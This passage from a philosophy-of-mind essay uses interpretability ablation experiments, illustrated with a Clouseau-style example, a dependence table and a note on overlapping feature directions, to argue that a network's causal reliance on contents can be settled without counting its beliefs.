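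In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science could point to the structure that a person has when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. Interpretability researchers look for such structures in artificial networks. The binding subspace is a candidate, though only for a few kinds of simple statement.

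### Finding the cause without a count

In a neural network, researchers can sometimes find out which content produced an answer without first settling how many beliefs were active. Suppose a network plays the part of Clouseau, and concludes that the butler is lying whenever the strengths of its "train" and "hotel" states add up to at least 0.5. Experimenters can remove either state and see whether the conclusion survives:

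| Train | Hotel | Without train | Without hotel | What the conclusion depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Fails | Survives | Train |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Fails | Survives | Train |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Fails | Fails | Both together |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Survives | Survives | Either one |

If any threshold for presence from 0.25 to 0.7 is acceptable, as in the example of the twelve features, the third row has two active states at some thresholds and none at others. But the network needed both states to reach its conclusion, so their causal role is settled even though the number of beliefs is not.

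The same method can deal with Stich's objection to Clark. In the first row, removing the train state might lead a later layer to retrieve the hotel state, and the conclusion would survive. Experimenters can prevent this by holding the hotel state at 0, its original level, while they remove the train state. If the conclusion then fails, the train state was responsible for it.

This kind of experiment requires directions that separate the two contents. Suppose "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" had directions with an overlap of 0.95. If only the first were active, with a coefficient of 1, removing everything along the second direction would reduce the first's readout to 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. Removing one content would nearly erase the other, so the experiment could not show which one caused Cynthia to go to the fridge.
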